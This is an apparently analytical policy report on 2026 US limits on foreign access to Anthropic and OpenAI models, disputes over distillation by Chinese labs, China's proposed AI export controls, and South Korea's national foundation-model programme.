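European leaders made their case the next day at a lunch with Trump and the heads of the main AI companies. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely, according to The National. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for close coordination with Washington but also said Europe had to catch up. President Emmanuel Macron, the host, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately. Diplomats expected the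 Europeans to avoid the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic and lobby for trusted-partner status instead.

The G7 leaders left the Evian summit without an agreement on access. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), France kept subjects off the agenda if the United States was likely to reject the other members' position. Leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing AI, but did not address other countries' wish for control over American and Chinese digital products. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported equitable access, but after 12 June they could no longer decide on access by themselves.

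The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier was more direct, saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Commission had proposed measures on chips, AI and cloud computing earlier in June, so the suspension strengthened a case it was already making. Canada's national AI strategy, in which the government promised to work with like-minded countries to give Canadians more choice of AI tools, also came out too early to be a response to the suspension.

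Reactions elsewhere were mostly political comment or quiet diplomacy. In Britain, Al Carns, an MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were using. The leaders of Japan, South Korea and India attended the summit, and India's company guest was a founder of the Indian developer Sarvam AI. There is little public record of the three governments protesting. Organisations from all three countries were reportedly part of the June expansion of Glasswing, which may have made private talks with Anthropic and Washington seem more useful than public protest.

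### The return of each model

Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter on 26 June. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A Canadian engineer at an approved American power company, for example, could use the model. The partners Anthropic described were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so foreign power companies still could not use it, and the Europeans did not get what they had asked for at Evian.

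On the same day, at the White House's request, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI expected a broader release within weeks. Access depended on government approval rather than nationality, so most Americans had to wait too.

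The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The company had also promised American agencies earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

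Sources differ on when foreign users regained access to Mythos 5, partly because of how Anthropic described its return. An update dated 1 July at the top of Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that access to both models "is now restored". But the post itself says that Mythos 5 had returned for a set of American organisations, and that Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to others, including foreign Glasswing partners. The 1 July date therefore applies to foreign access to Fable 5, but not to Mythos 5.

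| Model | Effect of the June order | American users | Users abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Not covered | Glasswing partners | Glasswing partners |
| Fable 5 | Suspended 12 June | Back 1 July | Back 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Suspended 12 June | Selected organisations from 26 June | No public date for a return |
| Mythos 5.1 | Released later, on 1 September | Selected organisations | None at release |

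It is unclear whether any foreign organisation had access to Mythos 5 during the three days before the suspension, so it may be wrong to say that foreign organisations "regained" it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it was still coordinating with Washington to include international partners, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

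### Whether a trusted-partner scheme exists

By December 2026 the United States had a trusted-partner scheme for companies, but no public scheme that gave countries access to models. In July the White House began requiring AI companies to get approval for the lists of partners that receive their most sensitive models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which cites CNBC. A White House official told CNBC that participation was voluntary, but a company might reasonably doubt that after the June suspension.

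The terms of the scheme are mostly secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the government's framework for evaluating advanced models. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a "trusted partner" programme that gave companies access to models before their public release. The government has not published a membership list, so outsiders cannot tell how many members are foreign.

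The nearest equivalent for countries is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November. The United States signed it with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All are members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) says Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign later. The signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and protect the ports, power and networks the industry needs, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither account mentions a right to use American models.

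Foreign institutions can still get access through individual companies. NATO's communications agency uses OpenAI models for cyber defence under the company's Daybreak programme, and UA.News' *OpenAI gives NATO access to AI models for cyber defense* puts the agency's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. But the White House must now approve the partner lists of several programmes, including Daybreak, so even NATO's access seems to depend on Washington's consent.

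### Britain's exchange of testing for access

Britain had tried to improve its position by making itself useful to AI developers. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Developers get expert scrutiny, and the British government learns early what new models can do. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but the Commerce Department's letter made no exception for Britain.

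In September, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

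Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated reason was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. The US government had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Aliyeva's *US shared secret AI tech with Britain* credits pressure from Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, but the account is secondhand and does not show how much his lobbying mattered.

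Testing has therefore won Britain early access for its testers, and perhaps a quicker reversal when Washington interfered. There is little sign that it won better access for British companies or hospitals, which lost Fable 5 on the same evening as French ones. The plan to give British banks Mythos Preview in April could reflect London's importance in finance as much as AISI's work. AISI is also easier to replace than ASML, because the United States has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

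### Building models or securing access

European researchers largely agreed that the suspension exposed a dangerous dependence, but disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin argued that the United States could shut off its models at any time and that Europe must develop and run its own, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing, modelled on Airbus. Matthias Hein of Tübingen thought Europe would need several providers because companies may stop releasing open-weight models.

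Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build models that compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He would instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity a competitor would need.

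The June suspension also shows a weakness in Röttger's plan. In a complaint quoted by MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion says it had a "contractual right" to use Fable 5, but Anthropic had to obey the government anyway. A contract with a developer offers little protection unless Washington also agrees to respect it or would suffer from breaking it. Investment did not guarantee an exemption either, since the order also covered citizens of the UAE, which had offered Washington money and data centres.

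The remaining option is a trade threat, which the European Union could make more credibly than the Netherlands could alone. But restricting exports of chipmaking machines would hurt European companies as well as American ones, and a threat to do so over a three-week suspension would be hard to believe. The threat might be more credible in response to a longer or wider ban.

A European model would have added little during the June suspension, because Europeans could still use Anthropic's older models. It would matter much more if Washington cut off all American models during a serious dispute. Geiping warned that such a cut-off could damage the whole economy once companies' processes depend on strong AI.

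Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines digital sovereignty as the ability to keep using critical technology during a conflict, which does not require self-sufficiency. Europe could meet that definition by negotiating access to the best American models while running weaker ones on its own computers for essential services. This would be much cheaper than trying to match Anthropic. But the weaker models would not replace Mythos, because they may miss software flaws that an attacker with a stronger model would find.

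### What work stopped and where users went

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after its public release, which limits how much foreign work could have depended on it. Carns named no specific hospital or research project in his complaint. Legion called the model "integral" to building and operating its platform, but that dependence must have been very recent. The suspension lasted less than three weeks and customers could still use older models, so most of them probably lost little directly.

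The order targeted foreigners, but Americans also lost access to both models. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's newest systems, which could have slowed its research, though no public estimate exists. The filter that helped end the controls also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, so Fable 5 returned slightly less convenient for users everywhere.

The longer wait for Mythos 5 may have harmed foreign organisations more. From late June, approved American companies could use it to find and repair flaws, while equally important banks and power companies abroad could not. Those with access to Mythos Preview had a partial substitute. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models about as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. A delay of several months could therefore use up much of the time for defensive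 work.

The evidence that the suspension diverted users to other models is weaker. No published data show how many foreign users switched models between 12 June and 1 July, or whether any switched back. The easiest substitutes were Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a customer could switch without becoming less dependent on the United States. Switching to Chinese open-weight models would have reduced that dependence, but those models were already growing in popularity before June.

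Bracy cites a Wired report that dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations were leaving American technology suppliers, or planning to, because they feared a "kill switch". That report covers American technology in general, and plans to leave do not show that anyone had switched AI models. Weekly figures for each country's use of American, European and Chinese models, before and after the suspension, would be much better evidence. A shift in June would count as lasting only if it continued after Fable 5 returned.

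## Limits on distillation and reliance on open Chinese models

The order of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using two American models. American developers also restrict what customers may do with a model's answers, and the most contested restriction is on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Washington wants to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. The outcome matters to middle-ranked states because some of their own developers use distillation, and many more build on Chinese open-weight models that may have benefited from it.

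### How distillation works

To distill a model, a developer sends a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, to a strong model, called the teacher. It collects the answers and usually discards the bad ones. It then trains a second model, the student, to give similar answers to the same prompts. The developer never sees the teacher's weights, and the student acquires some of the teacher's skill from the examples alone.

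*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that "distillation" once had a narrower meaning. Researchers trained a student model on the probabilities a teacher model gave to all the possible outputs, which carry more information than the chosen answer alone. An outside customer normally sees only the finished text.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supports tougher action against Chinese distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways to use a teacher:

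- It can write new training examples, which developers need because good text on the internet is finite.
- It can supply chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Many American developers hide these for that reason.
- It can clean training data by finding duplicates and errors.
- It can grade the student's work. Checking a sum needs no great ability, but judging whether a large program still works after translation into another programming language does.

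Much distillation is authorised. The *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when a company uses its own model as the teacher or when an open model's licence permits it. Black Forest Labs, a German company, distilled its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models.

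Unauthorised distillation uses the same techniques without the provider's permission. Some developers have disguised their identities to get round a provider's access limits. The practice also occurs outside China. Elon Musk testified in court in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

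Anthropic has made its accusations in three rounds, each measured in "exchanges" (a prompt and its answer). In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies: about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told a US Senate committee that Alibaba was responsible for nearly 29 million, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). In September it reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. It is unclear whether that total includes the exchanges reported earlier.

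Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in the charge. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and in September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It says distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

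China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, crediting changes to the model's design. In private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

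### Which limits reach other countries

The White House set out its position on 23 April 2026 in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4. It found that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, and previewed steps to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the distillers accountable. Michael Kratsios, who heads the office that issued the memorandum, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

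A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill to identify and punish distillers. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. When Reuters asked about distillation in mid-November, the department referred to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

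| Measure | Stage in 2026 | Reach in France, South Korea, India and Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' terms of use | In force | Bind any customer who accepts them |
| Providers' technical safeguards | In force and tightening | Can affect any user |
| White House memorandum | Issued in April | Places no direct duty on foreign developers |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee in April | Aimed at "entities of concern" |
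| Sanctions and Entity List designations | Threatened in July | Could affect companies that supply or help a listed developer |

The private rules therefore apply more widely than the government's. Providers commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and this applies to French and Korean companies as well as Chinese ones. If a provider hides its model's reasoning, customers in every country lose access to it. This partly supports Chatham House's suggestion that limits meant for China could stop middle powers from making small models cheaply. Middle powers could still distil open models, or buy permission to distil closed ones where a provider sells it.

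A company in Seoul that pays for access under its own name faces modest legal risk. Sokhansanj argues that under American law the developer does not own the copyright in a model's answers, that patent law is poorly suited to protecting them, and that a trade-secret claim would probably fail because any customer can obtain such answers. Breaking the terms of use is not normally a computer crime, although evading a block might be. The company would mainly risk losing its account or being sued for breach of contract.

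*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that Washington consider going further by adding distillers to the Entity List and sanctioning them under a 2022 law on intellectual-property theft. That law also covers anyone who gives significant support to the theft, so a company in Singapore that resold access to Claude could be at risk even if it trained no models.

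Singapore is also exposed because it hosts subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied these subsidiaries with AI services, which US export law allowed. The Atlantic Council wants resellers and business customers to disclose who owns them. Genuine Singaporean companies would then have to prove more about themselves before they could use the best models, as data centres already must under the November chip rule.

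### A small share of the tokens

The 29 million exchanges in the allegation against Alibaba would total 58 billion tokens if each contained 2,000 tokens. If a large model's initial training used 15 trillion tokens, the exchanges would equal about 0.4% of that amount.

The assumed length of each exchange may be too low. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whose estimate CNAS uses, put the 16 million exchanges reported in February at 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. At that rate, Alibaba would have collected between 270 and 725 billion tokens, still only 2–5% of the initial training data.

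But initial training is a poor comparison. In that phase a model gains general knowledge by learning to predict the next token across much of the public internet. In later training, developers have it imitate a much smaller set of high-quality solutions and then reward it for solving hard problems. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of such solutions for its R1 reasoning model. Even the lower figure of 58 billion is nine times that. Grading may need even fewer tokens, because a brief verdict from the teacher model can determine which of the student's strategies the training reinforces.

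CNAS makes a similar comparison but overstates it, saying that the tokens reported in February, divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". An equal division gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times as many as R1's set. The real division was very unequal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's set contained.

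These totals do not measure how useful the answers were. A developer may discard many of them, and a student model learns less from a thousand answers if they all solve nearly the same problem.

### How much distillation adds

Nobody has measured how much Chinese frontier models gained from distillation. According to CNAS, a direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has made limited measurements on publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on particular tests, but these gains may not carry over to much larger training runs.

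Test results do not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, since answers in those subjects may be easier to learn from, but Chinese companies may also have chosen to focus on commercially useful skills.

CNAS therefore relies mainly on evidence from behaviour. Companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to run such large campaigns if they gained nothing from them. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". China also has relatively few companies that sell the expert-written training data American developers buy. Distillation also saves computing power for the developer of the student model,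 because the teacher model runs on American machines. CNAS concludes that the United States should act before the evidence is complete, because the Chinese military and security services use Chinese models and each gain helps to train the next generation.

Sokhansanj replies that distillation may mostly help smaller models, or contribute only marginally to the best ones. He points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies Anthropic named in February, yet makes some of China's strongest models. He wants the US government to study how much distillation contributes before it restricts the practice itself. In the meantime, he wants the government to help American companies share information about fraudulent accounts and to prosecute people who evade blocks.

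His DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could count only the activity it detected on its own model. The US agencies say that DeepSeek has run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train its R1 and V3 models. But in the summary of their advisory, they give no figure for the development time these campaigns saved, so they do not answer his main question. CNAS's argument from the companies' behaviour has a similar gap. It shows that the companies expected distillation to be worth the expense, but even a small gain could be worth it if the data were cheap.

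IAPS and CNAS disagree about whether distillation can help with reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards successful attempts. IAPS says it may not, and adds that a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with a student model's earlier training. CNAS thinks the teacher can help by grading the student's attempts. If CNAS is right, distillation will remain useful as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning.

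Some newer evidence comes from delays at two Chinese companies. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its flagship GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

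The November chip rule took effect only on the 19th, so it can hardly explain why a model due that month was already late, though it could delay the release further. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on distillation would slow intermediate releases first, since those depend on training done after the initial run. He expected the limits on rented computing power to affect the large initial training runs behind new flagship models.

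These reports rest on a few unnamed sources, and Z.ai did not comment. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on a smaller existing model and which the company claims matches models several times its size. If so, Z.ai was still making progress while its flagship was late. Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta, according to one of the sources. Switching to these models will limit the slowdown unless Google and Meta tighten their safeguards too.

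### From Claude to Qwen to SEA-LION

Many foreign products depend on Chinese open-weight models. A legal commentary published by Mondaq gives figures on their use in mid-2026. Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen family had passed one billion downloads and formed the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

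These figures probably overstate China's share of finished products. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, which favours Chinese developers, and many downloads never lead to a product. Neither measure shows how much a particular government or industry relies on Chinese models.

Singapore's state-backed programme AI Singapore develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Mondaq reports that SEA-LION has switched to a base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, an earlier generation of the company's models. Adapting an existing model lets AI Singapore avoid the cost of initial training and spend its money on regional languages, but the quality of the result depends heavily on what Alibaba releases.

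American limits on distillation could therefore affect SEA-LION, a Singaporean project that has never sent Claude a prompt. Alibaba would have less material for later training, so its next open model would be weaker or later, and the next SEA-LION would start from a poorer base. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot give some support to the idea that the limits slow Chinese developers, though there are no reports that Alibaba has slowed down. There is no public evidence yet that the effect reaches SEA-LION.

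The harm would be gradual, because a downloaded copy of Qwen3 does not get worse when Alibaba loses access to Claude. AI Singapore would notice only when it wanted a better base model. It could also switch suppliers, since earlier SEA-LION versions used open models from Google and Meta. According to Mondaq, more than a third of the sovereign AI projects built on open models use American ones. Switching means repeating some of the adaptation and testing. Training a model from scratch, as South Korea requires in its national programme, avoids this dependence on outside developers but costs far more.

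Limits on distillation could also increase reliance on China. A developer in India or France that may not train on Claude's answers can train on those of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because Z.ai released that model under the permissive MIT licence. CNAS warns that once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, other Chinese companies can freely distil the result. Companies elsewhere can do the same, to the extent that the licence allows. Restrictions on American models would then send foreign developers to Chinese models, even while slowing the improvement of the Chinese models.

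### China's own limits

Beijing may also restrict access to Chinese models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters relied on three unnamed people and said it was unclear whether any limits would take effect.

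The government confirmed the general direction three months later. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by the commerce and science ministries on 16 October, proposes adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment. Companies must already register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad, but the ministries have excluded technology that is already public.

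According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporting a large model's core technology, including its weights, would require a licence if the model met any of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
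- It ranks among the world's top ten in mainstream evaluations, on measures such as overall performance, use, safety or training efficiency.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule for models that were also trained on "important data". Chinese regulators define this as information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. If that condition applies alongside the size and ranking tests, fewer models will need a licence. The ranking test could still cover some fairly small models, which foreign developers often find easiest to adapt, because it includes use and training efficiency.

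Under the draft, foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but lower-risk cases, such as a Chinese company's own overseas cloud, could get automatic licences. Releasing AI technology as open source would also qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would grant almost as soon as the company applied.

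This is awkward for governments seeking more control over their AI. Beijing would let customers freely use a model hosted on its Chinese provider's computers, but the provider can cut them off. Running the model independently, as a bank or ministry might want to, would require a license. A government that wanted a restricted model on its own servers might need Beijing to approve the transfer, unless the developer had already made the weights public.

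China's ministry presents the draft as narrow, and has promised easier terms for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led grouping. On 22 October an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes its assurance that AI companies could carry on selling "as usual". But foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so the registrations mainly showed that the interim system worked. They did not guarantee approval for stronger models later.

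Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's note of 20 November, says that the scope of the controls and the registration duty was still unsettled. That uncertainty matters to companies abroad even if the final rule is mild. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says that Indian businesses using DeepSeek or Qwen cannot be sure about future releases or the terms for running them.

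Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen, released in November, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They connect this with Chinese developers' efforts to keep dangerous cyber abilities away from hackers after the export proposal. Alibaba may also have wanted to earn more by selling access to the model. AI Singapore can keep using Qwen3, but if Alibaba withholds the weights of its smaller models too, the next SEA-LION will need a different base.

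## South Korea and Japan: national models on imported chips

A state that trains its own model from scratch does not depend on Alibaba's next release. South Korea has funded companies to do this since 2025, and Japan started a project in 2026 to build models for robots and factories. Both countries are reducing their dependence on foreign models, but they still rely on foreign chips because they train on Nvidia processors.

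### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project began in June 2025. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The government wanted Korean ones that performed at least 95% as well as the world's best, according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). 吳's *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型* (2026) puts the budget to 2027 at 530 billion won, or about $390 million. The government has also promised to give the teams building the models unpublished data from defence, diplomacy and public administration.

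The science ministry began the competition with five groups of companies, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, and a month later it admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place. Motif was eliminated in August. The other three were still competing in early December, and the ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027.

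The main prize is computing power. The ministry raised its support from about 768 Nvidia B200 processors in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second half, according to Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). An official valued the six months' rental at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team, according to 안's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (2026).

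A thousand B200s are equivalent to about 2,300 H100s by CSIS's ratios. If they ran for six months at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a seventh of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for a frontier model. The companies can add their own chips, but the state's contribution alone would not be enough to train a frontier model.

The table shows how the four teams in the August round scored on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. The scores come from Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026).

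| Lead developer | Model | Index score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China. But the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. Another 15 came from a Korean benchmark, 35 from experts and 25 from users. The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. Some critics suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

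The ministry's choice makes sense if the aim is to get Korean models into use, but it is harder to reconcile with the project's stated target, which was a percentage of frontier performance.

### What counts as independent

The rules required each team to develop its model from scratch, including data preparation and initial training. Shortly before the January decision, critics alleged that several entries had borrowed from Chinese models.

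The head of another Korean AI company claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a model by China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Upstage presented its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologised. Critics also noted similarities between SK Telecom's model and DeepSeek's published design, but SK Telecom stayed in the contest.

Naver Cloud had gone further by using the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which converts images into a form a language model can process, along with the weights Alibaba had trained. Naver argued that it had chosen a proven component and built the core of the model itself. The ministry ruled on 15 January that this failed the independence requirement, because teams could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and do the training themselves. NC AI lost on its total score.

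A model can reasonably count as independent if its developers used a published design but trained the weights themselves. Starting from random weights, they have to learn how to make the model work, and they can then repeat the process with changes. Developers who start with someone else's finished weights can skip that learning, and they cannot fully check what the original training put into the weights.

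The distinction matters less for continuity of supply. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, Naver could keep using the encoder it had downloaded, and might well be able to train a better one itself. The ruling concerned how Naver had built this model, which is a poor guide to what the company could do in that case.

Resetting the weights also does not rule out distillation. A team could start from random weights, train them largely on answers from Claude or Qwen, and still pass this test, even though much of its model's skill would come from a foreign model. The ministry's definition did not cover hardware either, since the ministry was supplying the Nvidia chips.

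### How good the models are

In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index listed five "notable" South Korean models for 2025, compared with 50 American and 30 Chinese ones. Stanford later told ZDNet Korea that the correct South Korean count was eight (*스탠퍼드, 韓 '주목 AI' 5→8개 정정…독파모 모델 대거 포함*). The revised American and Chinese counts are 59 and 35.

Epoch AI compiles the underlying list. A model can qualify by scoring well on tests, attracting many citations or costing enough to train. All four models in the August round qualified because their training had cost more than $1 million, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모 4개팀 AI 모델, 미 연구기관 ‘주목할 AI 모델’ 선정*. The government was lending each surviving team about $30 million worth of chips every six months, so a place on the list shows little more than that a team used its subsidy.

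The count also does not measure independence or breadth. The eight Korean models for 2025 include HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, the Naver model with the Qwen encoder. Four of the eight came from LG.

In August the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the gap between the Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round. In October he said it had widened since Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The teams may have gained on rivals in ordinary tests while falling further behind the few strongest models. Ryu may also have had a reason to emphasise the gap in October, because by then he was defending a much larger budget.

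LG opened K-EXAONE 2.5 to developers free of charge in November. *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the model scored 74.6 on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, compared with 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, it scored 59.2, compared with 64.0 for GLM-5.3.

These results put LG close to good Chinese open models, but LG ran the tests itself and chose DeepSeek's lighter model as the comparison, as 이 points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. The published comparison does not show how far LG is from the best American models.

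### A second, larger programme

The government decided that the contest was spreading its resources too thinly. It now plans to start a separate frontier programme in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public equity investment, almost nine times the original project's budget. Private investors must match the state's money. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reports that the government expects to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won on training data.

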